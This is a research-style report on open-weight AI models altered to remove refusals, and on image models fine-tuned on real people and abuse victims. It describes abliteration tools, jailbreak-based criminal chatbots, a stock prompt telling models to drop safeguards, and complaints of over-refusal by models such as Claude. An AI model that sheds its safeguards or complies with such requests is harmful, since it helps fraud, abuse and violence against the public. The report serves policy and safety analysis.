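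Producers also depend on a few developers for the original models. 10a Labs traced 57% of the altered models to Western originals, mostly Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Mistral's models, and 38% to Chinese ones. The Chinese share of new uploads rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43% and 51%. Alibaba's Qwen accounts for four fifths of the Chinese-based models. 10a Labs attributes this to availability, because producers tend to alter whatever good open-weight models people already use. The most popular sizes, between three and eight billion weights, run on a laptop or a home graphics card.

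### A tool that automated the work

Until late 2025, someone who wanted to abliterate a model had to understand something about how it worked internally. Then Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, a software developer, released a free program that finds the refusal direction and edits the weights automatically. According to WYSU, the process can take just a few minutes.

10a Labs found no models made with the program in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of the original altered models published that month. People published an average of about 89 original altered models a month in the 22 months before the program's release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to over 1,055.

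The tool probably doesn't account for the whole increase. It made 54% of the new originals in early 2026, which leaves about 155 a month from other or unknown methods, well above the earlier average of 89. That average covers almost two years of growing output, so the monthly rate just before the release was probably higher. But about 38% of all the originals have no information about which tool made them, and some of those may have come from this one too.

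People who used the program were also more likely to publish more than one model. About half of them published only one, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used fine-tuning.

### Do the models do what their labels claim?

Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models and five unaltered ones with 50 requests on subjects such as fraud, election disinformation and evading regulations. He wrote the requests with help from a DeepSeek model instead of using the standard test sets, which people might have used to train the altered models. GPT-5 classified the replies. In a sample of 300, its classifications of whether the model had complied matched Sokhansanj's 99.7% of the time.

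In the journal version of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, the altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. The preprint put the altered models' rate at 74.1%, a figure that 10a Labs and others still cite. Larger models were no more compliant than smaller ones. Compliance rose most for requests such as those for phishing scripts, from almost zero to over 75%, and least for requests that invited bias.

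The 80% is not an estimate for all 8,608 repositories, because Sokhansanj picked one model per family and favoured large and recent ones. He also counted partial answers as compliance. Compliance varied a lot among the unaltered models, and one from DeepSeek complied with 39% of the requests.

Lin and colleagues got similar results with different models and different requests. Their uncensored models answered 69.3% of 55 harmful requests, against 23.1% for safety-trained ones. They counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as an answer. They also compared variants with the models their makers had started from:

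| How people made the variant | Compliance of the starting models | Compliance of the variants |
|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 20.6% | 77.6% |
| Abliteration | 12.5% | 68.0% |
| Merging | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Compression | 71.9% | 68.1% |

Fine-tuning and abliteration removed refusals. Merging and compression changed little, because most of the models being merged or compressed had already stopped refusing. A compressed copy of an altered model is therefore about as compliant as the altered model itself, which is one reason to include copies when estimating how easy altered models are to get.

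Two AI judges in the same study also rated the uncensored models' replies as more harmful, at over 4 on a five-point scale compared with under 2. Neither study checked whether the instructions would work.

### What people build with them

Most altered models run on people's own computers, where nobody else can see what they are for. The best available evidence of their purpose is what makers write about their models and what programmers build on them.

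Lin and colleagues searched the descriptions of the 11,598 models they studied for stated purposes. The most common were general uncensored output (about 5,000 models), sexual or otherwise adult role play (3,446), sexual content (2,411) and adult storytelling (2,369). Many models appear in more than one group. Only 413 descriptions mentioned offensive cybersecurity, and 238 mentioned hateful or insulting speech.

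10a Labs looked at programs on GitHub and found 1,643 that use or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37%, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. Most attracted little attention, and all of them together had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's form of bookmark), or roughly seven per program.

10a Labs classed 411 of the programs, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. The figure is uncertain because the company relied on a single pass by an AI classifier, without comparing its decisions with human ones or measuring how often it was wrong. It classed the other 75% as "ambiguous" and none as harmless, not even programs that process documents. The "malicious" category included programs whose content exploits the lack of safeguards, as well as those for hacking and fraud. Only nine of the 1,643 programs were dedicated malware generators.

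Lin and colleagues got a much lower figure. Two security professionals read the candidate projects by hand and identified 229 that ran on uncensored models. They classed 14 of these (6%) as malicious and judged that most of the others had benign purposes. All 14 were for adult role play or storytelling, which many people would not call malicious. The study's sample is smaller and older, but people made the decisions and had to agree on them.

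The growth in applications began before Weidmann's tool existed. 10a Labs counted about 30 new applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025, with the acceleration starting in mid-2025. It links this increase to a registry that lets people install a model with one command, which 43% of the applications mention in their documentation. Dolphin, an uncensored model family available there, powers 30% of all the applications. The timing fits, but better models and growing interest in AI programming could also have contributed. GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 results per query, so 10a Labs probably missed many applications with Chinese, Japanese or Korean descriptions.

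### Companies that sell access

Companies have started offering access to altered models for people who don't want to run them themselves. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on a major marketplace for model access, but the market has grown since then.

Venice.ai sells access to 144 models, including well-known closed ones. According to 10a Labs, it commissioned the creator of the Dolphin family to make an uncensored version of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, and reported that this version refused 2.2% of requests. Venice charges $0.20 per million input tokens for one uncensored model and $0.50 for another aimed at role play. It also sells a model altered with Weidmann's tool.

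Hobbyists quickly took up the commissioned model and published 73 compressed and converted versions of it. On GitHub, 77 projects use either the model or Venice's service. At least one of those projects imitates WormGPT, a chatbot that criminals advertised on underground forums.

Smaller services mostly sell adult entertainment. Lin and colleagues confirmed that 52 web applications ran on uncensored open-weight models, 37 of them for adult role play. Almost half of the 52 used at least one model whose licence restricts commercial use.

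Abliteration.ai, a Palo Alto startup, markets its service to professionals. By early September 2026 it was selling access to an altered version of GLM-5.3, a strong open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released shortly before. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that the startup used orthogonalisation, the projection used in abliteration, and that it claims the model's reasoning and coding are unchanged. A spokesperson said the startup's models still won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm.

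*Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) reports that the company does not offer the altered weights for download. Because it runs the model itself, it could in principle monitor customers and close accounts, much as the developers of closed models do, but it has chosen to do little of this by default. Its page, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, advertises that it retains no data unless customers want it to, and offers a filter for which customers can set their own rules. The filter can allow, refuse, rewrite, redact or escalate each request, and it sends the reasons to the customer's own logs. This protects a business from misuse by its own staff or users, but does not stop a customer who intends harm and sets no rules.

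The company also had no robust identity checks, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. Gizmodo quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called it alarming that American companies were selling dangerous capabilities without regulation.

Closing one such service might have little effect, because resellers already combine several. AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* offers a single connection to altered versions of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from multiple hosts, and automatically switches to another host if one is unavailable. The source is a vendor's advertisement, so it is evidence that such services exist, but not of how many people use them.

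### The case for altered models

The most common complaint is that models refuse harmless requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers objected that it turned down benign questions that touched on cybersecurity or biology, according to Gizmodo. Abliteration.ai calls this "refusal theater". The complaint has some merit, since refusing a biology student's harmless question deprives the student of an answer without making anyone safer. But abliteration suppresses refusals of dangerous questions as well as harmless ones. Abliteration.ai keeps some refusals in its own product and sells a filter for adding more, which suggests that many buyers don't want a model with no limits and are largely paying to decide for themselves what the model refuses.

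Security researchers may have to write an attack to test a defence, and a model that refuses to write attacks is of little use to them. Abliteration.ai's co-founder, who gives his name as Devon, told TechCrunch, according to SC Media, that defenders should be able to "move as fast as possible" by modelling what attackers do. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, and Samuel Hunter of NCITE told NPR that altered models have legitimate uses, such as catching criminals or simulating terrorist attacks for police training and planning.

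This is a good argument for giving such models to people who can show that they are defenders, but a weaker one for selling them without checking who is buying, because an attacker gets the same help. Security work doesn't always require altered models. SC Media notes that some security companies find them valuable for advanced testing, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models. Security research also doesn't explain why most altered models exist, since under 4% of the models Lin and colleagues found mentioned offensive cybersecurity.

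Another argument for altered models is privacy. Someone who runs a model at home can ask about an illness, a divorce or a legal problem without a company recording the conversation. That is a real advantage, but an unaltered open-weight model provides the same privacy. Removing refusals helps only if the unaltered model won't discuss the subject, and then the complaint is about needless refusals, not privacy. Customers of a hosted altered model give up most of the privacy anyway, since their requests go to someone else's server and they have to trust the host's promise not to keep them.

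Fiction is probably a bigger motive than either, judging by the number of altered models whose descriptions mention role play or storytelling. Novels contain murder, cruelty and sex, and writers have good reason to be annoyed when a model keeps softening their villains. However, a model for fiction does not need to help with real explosives or fraud. Someone could fine-tune it on adult or violent stories and include examples of refusal on other subjects, although fine-tuning can weaken refusals more widely than its maker intends. Abliteration is easier but does not distinguish between subjects. Services for adult role play also have trouble enforcing the limits they set. Lin and colleagues describe one whose users kept looking for ways around its ban on sexual role play involving children.

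Weidmann's own reasons are more political. He told NPR that AI models are tools for processing and retrieving information, much like search engines, and that some criminals will use any tool. He also objects that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, which he thinks creates a stifling intellectual climate. His most serious worry is that existing power structures will become permanent if only powerful people have unrestricted models.

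The comparison with a search engine overlooks that a chatbot responds to the person using it rather than just returning documents. Hunter said that some abliterated models cheerfully praise a user's idea of building a bomb, and he worried about the effect on someone with no other social contact. The risk varies because some altered models flatter users less than others, but search results carry less of it.

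Weidmann's argument is stronger when it concerns who makes the rules, as the political censorship in DeepSeek's R1 showed. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, makes a similar complaint about the companies' control, though its concerns are very different. It points out that developers measure safety privately, against their own standards, and don't have to publish the results. It proposes public tests by specialists, including tests of how well a model resists abliteration, and obligations for the companies that host models. Weidmann would instead let each user remove the rules, but one can agree with him about the problem and still prefer outside scrutiny.

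His argument about power is strongest against a world in which governments and large companies keep unrestricted models for themselves. It is weaker as a justification for removing refusals from models people can already download, because abliteration doesn't make a model more capable, and the most capable models are closed. WYSU cites the *International AI Safety Report*, commissioned by the British government, which puts open-weight models less than a year behind closed ones. The gap stays that small only because companies such as Meta, Google and Alibaba keep releasing new open-weight models. Makers of altered models therefore still depend on a few powerful companies, which could stop publishing weights at any time.

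Wider access also doesn't help everyone equally. An unrestricted model might help a journalist investigate a government, but it might also help a fraudster target the public. Ordinary people gain power only if the first kind of use outweighs the second, which Weidmann assumes. He is working to keep his tool available in case platforms such as Hugging Face start removing abliterated models.

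## What harm has come from altered image generators?

People have made tens of thousands of image models that generate likenesses of real people, nearly all of them women. Offenders have made others that generate likenesses of children whose abuse was already filmed or photographed. Nobody knows what share of abusive AI images comes from such models.

An altered image model can often produce content that the original could not, unlike a text model that has only lost its refusals. A small adapter is enough to teach an image model one person's likeness or one kind of content. The main safeguard on an image model is usually a filter, which developers often supply as separate code that home users can leave out.

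### Models of real people

The best evidence of scale comes from *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), which examined Civitai, a website for sharing image models. Uploaders there can tag a model "Celebrity". Models with this tag are almost always meant to produce realistic photographs of a particular person, and usually carry that person's name. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of these models, four fifths of them adapters, and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022.

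Many of the people depicted were not celebrities in the usual sense. More than 1,000 of the models had tags linking the person to Instagram, and one of these people had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women, one a man and two mixed groups. Most of the 100 depicted actors or musicians, but 14 depicted adult film performers and 13 depicted internet personalities.

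As with altered text models, a few people uploaded many of the models. Of the 2,804 accounts that uploaded a "Celebrity" model, half uploaded only one, while a single account uploaded 975. Tips for all the models totalled about $1,500, so most uploaders were probably not doing it for the money.

Tags can be wrong, so the researchers also checked a second set by hand. They collected 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two popular families of open-weight image models, from Civitai and Hugging Face. They left out variants that few people used and read the names and descriptions of the rest. About 2,080 variants, 1,884 on Civitai and 197 on Hugging Face, were meant to depict identifiable people. Of these, 96% depicted women.

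The practice of making models of real people was also growing. Uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out. Models of real people made up 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the Flux ones. Among Flux adapters on Civitai, their share for December 2024 was 44%.

It is much harder to tell how many of these models people used for sexual pictures. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy", and well under 1% were tagged for nudity, but Civitai already banned sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had good reason to avoid such tags. The researchers made no images, for ethical reasons, and nobody can see what people do with a model at home. One download may lead to thousands of pictures or none. The 14.9 million downloads therefore show strong demand for models of real people, but not how many abusive images were made or how many people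 were victims.

### The Civitai ban and the re-uploads

In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, under pressure from its payment processors. It deleted at least 50,000 of them, according to a paper by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich. That is consistent with the earlier count, which would have reached roughly 46,000 by May if people had kept adding about 2,400 models a month, as they did in December 2024.

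Civitai gave uploaders brief notice before deleting the models, and its users organised to save them. Wagner and Cetinic had kept a list of the deleted models, with a digital fingerprint of each file. Using that list, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face in July 2025. The re-uploaders had given them generic names, such as "Test model", and kept a separate index identifying each one. The vast majority depicted female celebrities, though two depicted Vladimir Putin and might have been used for satire.

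Those 5,000 models are about a tenth of what Civitai deleted. More must survive, because volunteers were still uploading models when 404 Media published its article, and other copies remain on private computers. The ban probably reduced casual use, though people who knew about the index lost little access. Someone who searched Hugging Face for an actress's name would not have found her model, whereas on Civitai her name was usually in the title.

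Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, the models were still on its site more than a week later, and dozens of others had file names that openly described a pornographic purpose. A spokeswoman said the company was always working to identify content that broke its rules, and asked people to report any they found. When Transformer sent the company a list of links, it removed only some of the models. One that remained on 24 July referred to an actress at the age of 15. The company had not banned the most prolific uploaders either, and a brief search found many more models on their accounts.

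A year later, the site faced a similar complaint about image-editing tools that people can use there without downloading anything. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, tested nine of the most popular, and seven produced a fake nude of a woman when plainly asked, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026). The same article reports that only 3% of tools had any moderation, a figure that must refer to a larger group than the nine. Another account of the study, *73 % des requêtes sont à caractère sexuel*, puts the share of sexual requests at 73%. France's High Commissioner for Children referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026). The test is stronger evidence about the host than about altered models, since an ordinary image editor without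 a filter might do the same.

### Child sexual abuse material

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to get it removed, publishes the most detailed figures. These figures cover realistic AI material and exclude cartoons and drawings.

| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI still images | About 7,000 (calculated) | 4,586 | 6,310 |
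| AI videos | 13 | 3,443 | Not included |
| Reports containing AI material | 193 | 491 | Not included |

The 2025 figure for still images comes from the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, and the video figures come from its *Harm without limits* (2026). The IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts reports rather than individual images, and one report can contain many images.

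The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. The 2024 total was therefore a little over 7,000, and all but 13 of those items were still images. If the IWF counted both years in the same way, the increase came entirely from videos, which rose from 13 to thousands, while still images fell by about a third.

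The IWF (2026) announced in October that it had found more still images of AI-generated child sexual abuse in the first half of the year than in the whole of 2025. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives the number as 6,310 and the increase as 40%, though the increase is 38% when measured against the 4,586 images in the IWF's annual data.

AI images made up 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that the IWF recorded in 2025, and 97% of the AI images depicted girls. AI images were more likely than other images to fall into the most severe legal category (23% compared with 15%), but also more likely to fall into the least severe. The difference was clearer for videos, with 65% of AI videos in the most severe category compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

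Analysts cannot see what people keep offline or send through encrypted networks, so the real totals are certainly higher than all these numbers.

### Which images come from altered models?

A picture rarely shows which model made it. IWF analysts record an image as AI-generated only when its source or its metadata, the information stored inside the file, indicates that it is. The metadata sometimes names the model and adapters, but people can remove it. As AI images become more realistic, analysts are more likely to class them as photographs.

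The IWF's totals include images from closed services and unknown tools, and omit altered-model images that nobody has found or recognised as AI, so they do not measure the output of altered models. The rise in 2026 could mean that more people are using altered models, that the same people are making more pictures, or that other tools have become easier to misuse.

The strongest evidence about altered models comes from finding the models themselves. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 custom models on one dark-web forum. Some produced likenesses of identified abuse victims, and others of child actors, influencers or young athletes. In 2024, the charity had described one offender who shared fine-tuned models of 128 victims. These are open models altered for abuse, but counting them does not show how many images people have made with them.

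The IWF also calls open-source models the "tool of choice" for offenders who generate this material. Its analysts have seen offenders warn each other against online services such as Grok Imagine, xAI's image generator, because the company might identify them. Some forums ban members who try to use these services. This is good evidence about those forums, but their members care unusually strongly about anonymity, and a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate probably doesn't belong to one.

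Other cases involve closed products rather than community-built variants. In January 2026 someone posted 16 images on a dark-web forum and claimed to have made them with Grok Imagine. Three were illegal under UK law, but the IWF could not verify where they came from. A man convicted in Britain in 2024 had used a 3D graphics program with an AI function to turn ordinary photographs of real children into abuse images.

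Commercial "nudify" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, are harder to classify because customers cannot tell what kind of model produces the pictures. The company behind such an app may run an altered open model on its servers, an unaltered one or somebody else's closed service. International Business Times' *Hundreds of Innocent-Looking AI Apps Secretly Hid Sexual Deepfake Tools* describes a network of more than 400 apps and websites that posed as tools such as pet-photo editors and language tutors. Customers paid to have pictures made and never handled a model themselves. In September 2026, 27 of the apps were on Google Play, with over 350,000 downloads in total.

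Altered models can also reach people through websites. The IWF found subscription sites that let customers generate images from a choice of models of children, some clearly based on known victims. It would therefore be wrong to attribute every image from a website to a closed model, or every AI image to an altered one.

Reports from victims don't establish what harm altered image generators have caused either. Under-18s in Britain can report sexual images of themselves through a service called Report Remove. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports of images that the children believed someone had faked or manipulated, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) notes that some of the images may have come from ordinary editing software rather than AI.

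The number of adapters may also become a less reliable measure of the problem. According to the IWF, some newer models can reproduce a particular child's likeness without extra training. If offenders switch to these models, the number of custom models could fall while the number of images keeps rising.

### Harm to the people depicted

The clearest link between an altered model and a victim is the case of a woman, now in her twenties, whom the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) calls Olivia. Someone she trusted abused her between the ages of three and eight, and pictures of the abuse have circulated ever since. Offenders have trained adapters on those pictures and offered the adapters for free, so that strangers can make new images of her as a child.

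Another survivor, whom *The Guardian* called Megan, said she was distressed by what people could do with her pictures and feared that altered versions might make it look as if the abuse had not harmed her. In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, nearly 70% of survivors whose abuse had been recorded constantly feared that someone who had seen the images would recognise them, and 30% said this had already happened. The survey predates today's image generators, but a model that keeps producing new pictures gives survivors more reason for the same fear.

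Fake sexual images can cause harm even when no physical abuse has taken place. A girl whose classmates used a nudify app on her picture when she was 14 said the result carried "the same shame and the same guilt as a real photo". The Children's Commissioner for England found that some girls posted less online to protect themselves, and compared this to avoiding walking home alone at night. The IWF has also heard from girls whom extortionists threatened with fake nudes. These accounts show how such images affect people, but they don't establish that altered models produced them. There is less direct evidence about the women depicted by models on Civitai, because Hawkins and colleagues studied the models and did not interview the people depicted.

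AI abuse material has real victims when the model was trained on pictures of real children, although some people argue that such material is victimless or could even give offenders a harmless substitute. When the children are wholly invented, the harm depends on whether viewing the images makes someone more or less likely to abuse a child, and the evidence on that is weaker. The IWF says nothing supports the idea of a safe substitute. It cites a 2021 survey of 5,171 people who used abuse material, in which 44% said viewing it had made them think about seeking contact with children and 37% said they had sought it. But the survey was anonymous and covered abuse material in general, and it cannot show that the viewing caused the contact.

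Even wholly invented images can harm real children by taking up investigators' time and delaying help. Police who find a realistic picture have to work out whether the child exists and is in danger.

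## What harm has come from altered language models, and how much do they add?

There is less public evidence of harm from altered language models than from altered image generators. An image model made to depict one woman has an obvious purpose and an identifiable victim. An altered language model might write a phishing email or a love story, and the text doesn't show which model wrote it. Researchers have therefore mostly studied what criminals sell and how models behave in tests.

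### Criminal chatbot services

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the most systematic study of chatbots sold for crime, covers 2023. It found 14 such services among 13,353 listings on nine underground marketplaces and forums. Sellers promised that the chatbots would produce malicious code, phishing emails and scam websites, and charged up to $199 a month. By comparison, one conventional piece of malware on an underground forum cost $399.

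The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services, two of them as free samples. They also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but received nothing, and forum users had complained of similar experiences. WormGPT's two cryptocurrency addresses received 84 payments totalling $28,325 in less than two months. That is a good income for one seller but suggests few customers, and the payments don't show whether buyers received a working service.

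A service's name and advertising are poor guides to the model behind it:

| Service | Model behind it | Altered weights? |
|---|---|---|
| WormGPT, 2023 | GPT-J (open) | Unclear, but GPT-J had no refusals to remove |
| FreedomGPT, 2023 | An uncensored Llama 2 (open) | Yes |
| BadGPT and XXXGPT, 2023 | GPT-3.5 (closed) | No |
| Evil-GPT and WolfGPT, 2023 | Older OpenAI models (closed) | No |
| First WormGPT successor, 2025 | Grok (closed) | No |
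| Second WormGPT successor, 2025 | Mixtral (open) | No sign of it |
| Xanthorox, 2026 | Commercial models, including Gemini (closed) | No |

Lin and colleagues classed five of the nine services they studied as running on "uncensored" models, but they used the word for any model that answers without filtering. Evil-GPT and WolfGPT passed requests to older OpenAI models. DarkGPT claimed to do the same, and all three stopped working when OpenAI retired those models in January 2024. FreedomGPT, which ran on an altered Llama 2, still worked that March, as did three services that relied on jailbreaks.

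The study also found 198 free chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, websites where people can publish chatbots built on other companies' models. Four of the five models behind them were closed. The chatbots on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses each, compared with 3,800 for a sample of popular ordinary ones. Much of that use may not have been criminal. The study included any chatbot that the researchers' software flagged for unsafe text and that gave a usable answer to a malicious test request at least once in three tries. A chatbot that people mainly used for unfiltered conversation could have met both conditions.

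The tools varied in quality. DarkGPT and EscapeGPT wrote malicious code that compiled and got past VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, though code that compiles may still not do what the buyer wanted. WolfGPT's phishing emails were readable and evaded a spam filter.

WormGPT's maker closed it in 2023, blaming media attention, but other sellers kept using the name. TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum* quotes Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks, who calls the name a "recognizable brand" for uncensored chatbots. Simonovich investigated two of the successors in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (2025). One sends its customers' messages to xAI's Grok with a jailbreak attached, and the other runs on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, according to The Decoder's *Cybercriminals are upgrading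 WormGPT with new AI models*.

CyberScoop reports that both wrote phishing emails and password-stealing code when Simonovich tested them. He told The Record, in *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025*, that the sellers had used system prompts to change how the models behaved and were not exploiting a flaw in either model. So even the service built on an open-weight model seems to have depended on instructions rather than altered weights.

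Closed models suit these sellers because they are usually more capable and the seller needs no hardware to run them. But studies of criminal services can only cover what people sell. Someone who downloads an altered model and runs it at home has no reason to buy a subscription or advertise on a forum, so altered models may play a larger part in crime than the table suggests.

### Servers left open to the internet

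Some private use is visible by accident. Ollama, a popular free program for running models, normally accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on, but owners can set it to accept requests from elsewhere. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys scanned the internet for 293 days and found 175,108 computers in 130 countries running Ollama that strangers could reach, according to SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*. Over a third appeared in the scans only once, and about 23,000 accounted for most of the observations.

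According to a January 2026 Reuters report carried by Newsmax, researchers could read the system prompts of about a quarter of the models they observed. They judged that 7.5% of those models could enable harmful activity, including hacking, fraud, harassment, theft of personal data and, in some cases, child sexual abuse material.

The harmful prompts SentinelLABS could see therefore covered just under 2% of all the models, and there is no way to know whether the hidden prompts were similar. SentinelLABS also gives a narrower count of at least 201 computers using a standard prompt that tells the model to drop its safeguards.

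Neither figure measures how many of the models had altered weights. A search of system prompts could miss an abliterated model, which doesn't need an instruction to stop refusing, and would count an ordinary model told to ignore its rules. The scan recorded how owners had set up their models, and a harmful prompt doesn't establish that anyone used the model to commit a crime. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne described the use of these computers as "some of it legitimate, some obviously criminal".

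Strangers could also use an exposed computer to write spam or phishing messages at its owner's expense. ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* describes people looking for such computers. Analysts judged most of the attempts to be reconnaissance. In one campaign, someone asked harmless questions, such as how many states the United States has, to find out which models would reply.

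### A test of help for terrorists

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, which works to stop terrorists from exploiting technology, reported the first results of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. The organisation tested 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 replies. The requests covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse on its list. Each request was a single text message, with no jailbreak and no second attempt after a refusal.

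The testers wrote three versions of each request, one stating a harmful purpose, one giving no harmful purpose, and one claiming that the user was a researcher. When the stated purpose changed from harm to research and the technical content stayed the same, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. Many of the safeguards evidently depended on what users said about themselves, which a model cannot check.

The models refused fully in 57% of replies. In another 15%, they warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it. In about a third of all replies, they gave more practical help with weapons or large-scale attacks than a normal web search would. They refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but complied with roughly two thirds of those about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations.

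Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, were the safest, followed closely by China's MiniMax. Closed models were not consistently safer than open ones. The clearest difference was in two community-built variants whose makers had deliberately removed their safety training, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Both rates are higher than the 80% average that Sokhansanj found for altered models using a different set of requests.

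#### What compliance leaves out

A compliance rate measures how often a model answers requests rather than refusing them. A model can answer every request and still give instructions that are wrong or that anyone could easily find elsewhere. Even a correct and useful answer causes no physical harm until someone acts on it, and a test cannot show whether anyone would.

Tech Against Terrorism tried to deal with the first two problems. For each request, it had an AI agent run equivalent web searches to gather what a competent person could find in a similar time, then compared the results with the model's reply. For chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, it also checked whether the replies were accurate. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the public information, and nine gave accurate content that someone could act on.

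This is much better evidence than compliance alone, but a model counted if it gave just one such answer, and a determined person may find more than an automated search does. The organisation calls its figures lower bounds because a user who argued with a refusal would often get more. That is reasonable for the compliance rates, but the figures are not lower bounds on harm, since nobody tried to carry out the instructions.

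Tech Against Terrorism also keeps a record of more than 30 real plots or attacks in which people got practical help from AI, involving at least 11 tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. The record covers AI tools in general rather than altered models specifically, and it can't show that a plot would have failed without AI. In covert tests, the US government had already obtained attack plans from four ordinary consumer services, so a plotter doesn't necessarily need an altered model.

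### Compared with what?

To measure marginal uplift, researchers have to compare what happens when someone has the model with what would have happened otherwise. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for doing this with open-weight models:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
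3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defences could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They assessed seven earlier studies of misuse this way and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six did not show on their own that open models had increased the risk, though they were not necessarily wrong.

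Kapoor and colleagues also judged the added risk from software that finds security weaknesses to be low, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new models too. They judged the added risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because fine-tuned models like those on Civitai make it much easier for people without technical skill to produce them.

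For an altered model, uplift can be written as

uplift = P(success with the altered model) − P(success with the best alternative)

where P is the probability that a person manages to do the harm. The best alternative might be a web search, an unaltered open-weight model or a jailbroken closed one, and the choice can change the answer completely.

Suppose, for illustration, that a fraudster has a 10% chance of success with a search engine and a 25% chance with either a jailbroken closed model or an altered open one. The altered model adds 15 percentage points over the search engine but nothing over the jailbroken model. If the closed model's developer then blocks the jailbreak, the search engine becomes the best alternative, and the altered model adds 15 points over that. Better safeguards on closed models can therefore increase how much altered models add, even if the altered models haven't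 improved.

People who study terrorism disagree about how much AI adds. Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin argued in 2026 that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient but does not transform terrorism. They noted that terrorists have usually favoured technologies that are cheap, accessible, simple and easy to adapt. Tech Against Terrorism accepts most of this reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that an altered model on a private computer has all of those qualities and nobody can monitor it.

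Tech Against Terrorism also argues that a model might contribute to harm over a long conversation by correcting a mistake, helping to justify a target or encouraging someone who was having doubts, even if no single piece of information was decisive. This is plausible for isolated people who are becoming radicalised, but it is hard to measure, and comparing single answers with search results would miss it.

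### The safety gap

Another way to assess an altered model is to compare it with the model its maker started from. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, call the difference in dangerous capability before and after someone removes the safeguards the "safety gap". They estimate a model's effective dangerous capability, E, as

E = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related subjects that the model gets right. The questions are mostly harmless, so models rarely refuse them. Compliance is measured on a separate set of openly dangerous requests. The safety gap is E after the safeguards are removed minus E before.

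In tests of Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, accuracy on biology rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Removing safeguards hardly changed accuracy. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests, while altered ones complied with up to 95%.

At 85% accuracy, a rise in compliance from 5% to 95% increases E (compliance multiplied by accuracy) from about 0.04 to 0.81, a gain of 0.77. At 55% accuracy, the same rise increases E by about 0.50. Removing refusals therefore tends to increase E more in larger models, which are usually more accurate. The Qwen 2.5 models followed this pattern.

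The result is a strong argument against judging an open-weight model only by its official version. E stayed below 0.05 for most of the original models regardless of size, so tests with safeguards in place hid the growth in their knowledge.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Each question had four possible answers, so a model that complied with 95% of requests but guessed at random would still score 0.25 × 0.95, or about 0.24. Dombrowski and colleagues also warn that a model may be worse at answering dangerous questions than the harmless ones used as a substitute, which would make E too high.

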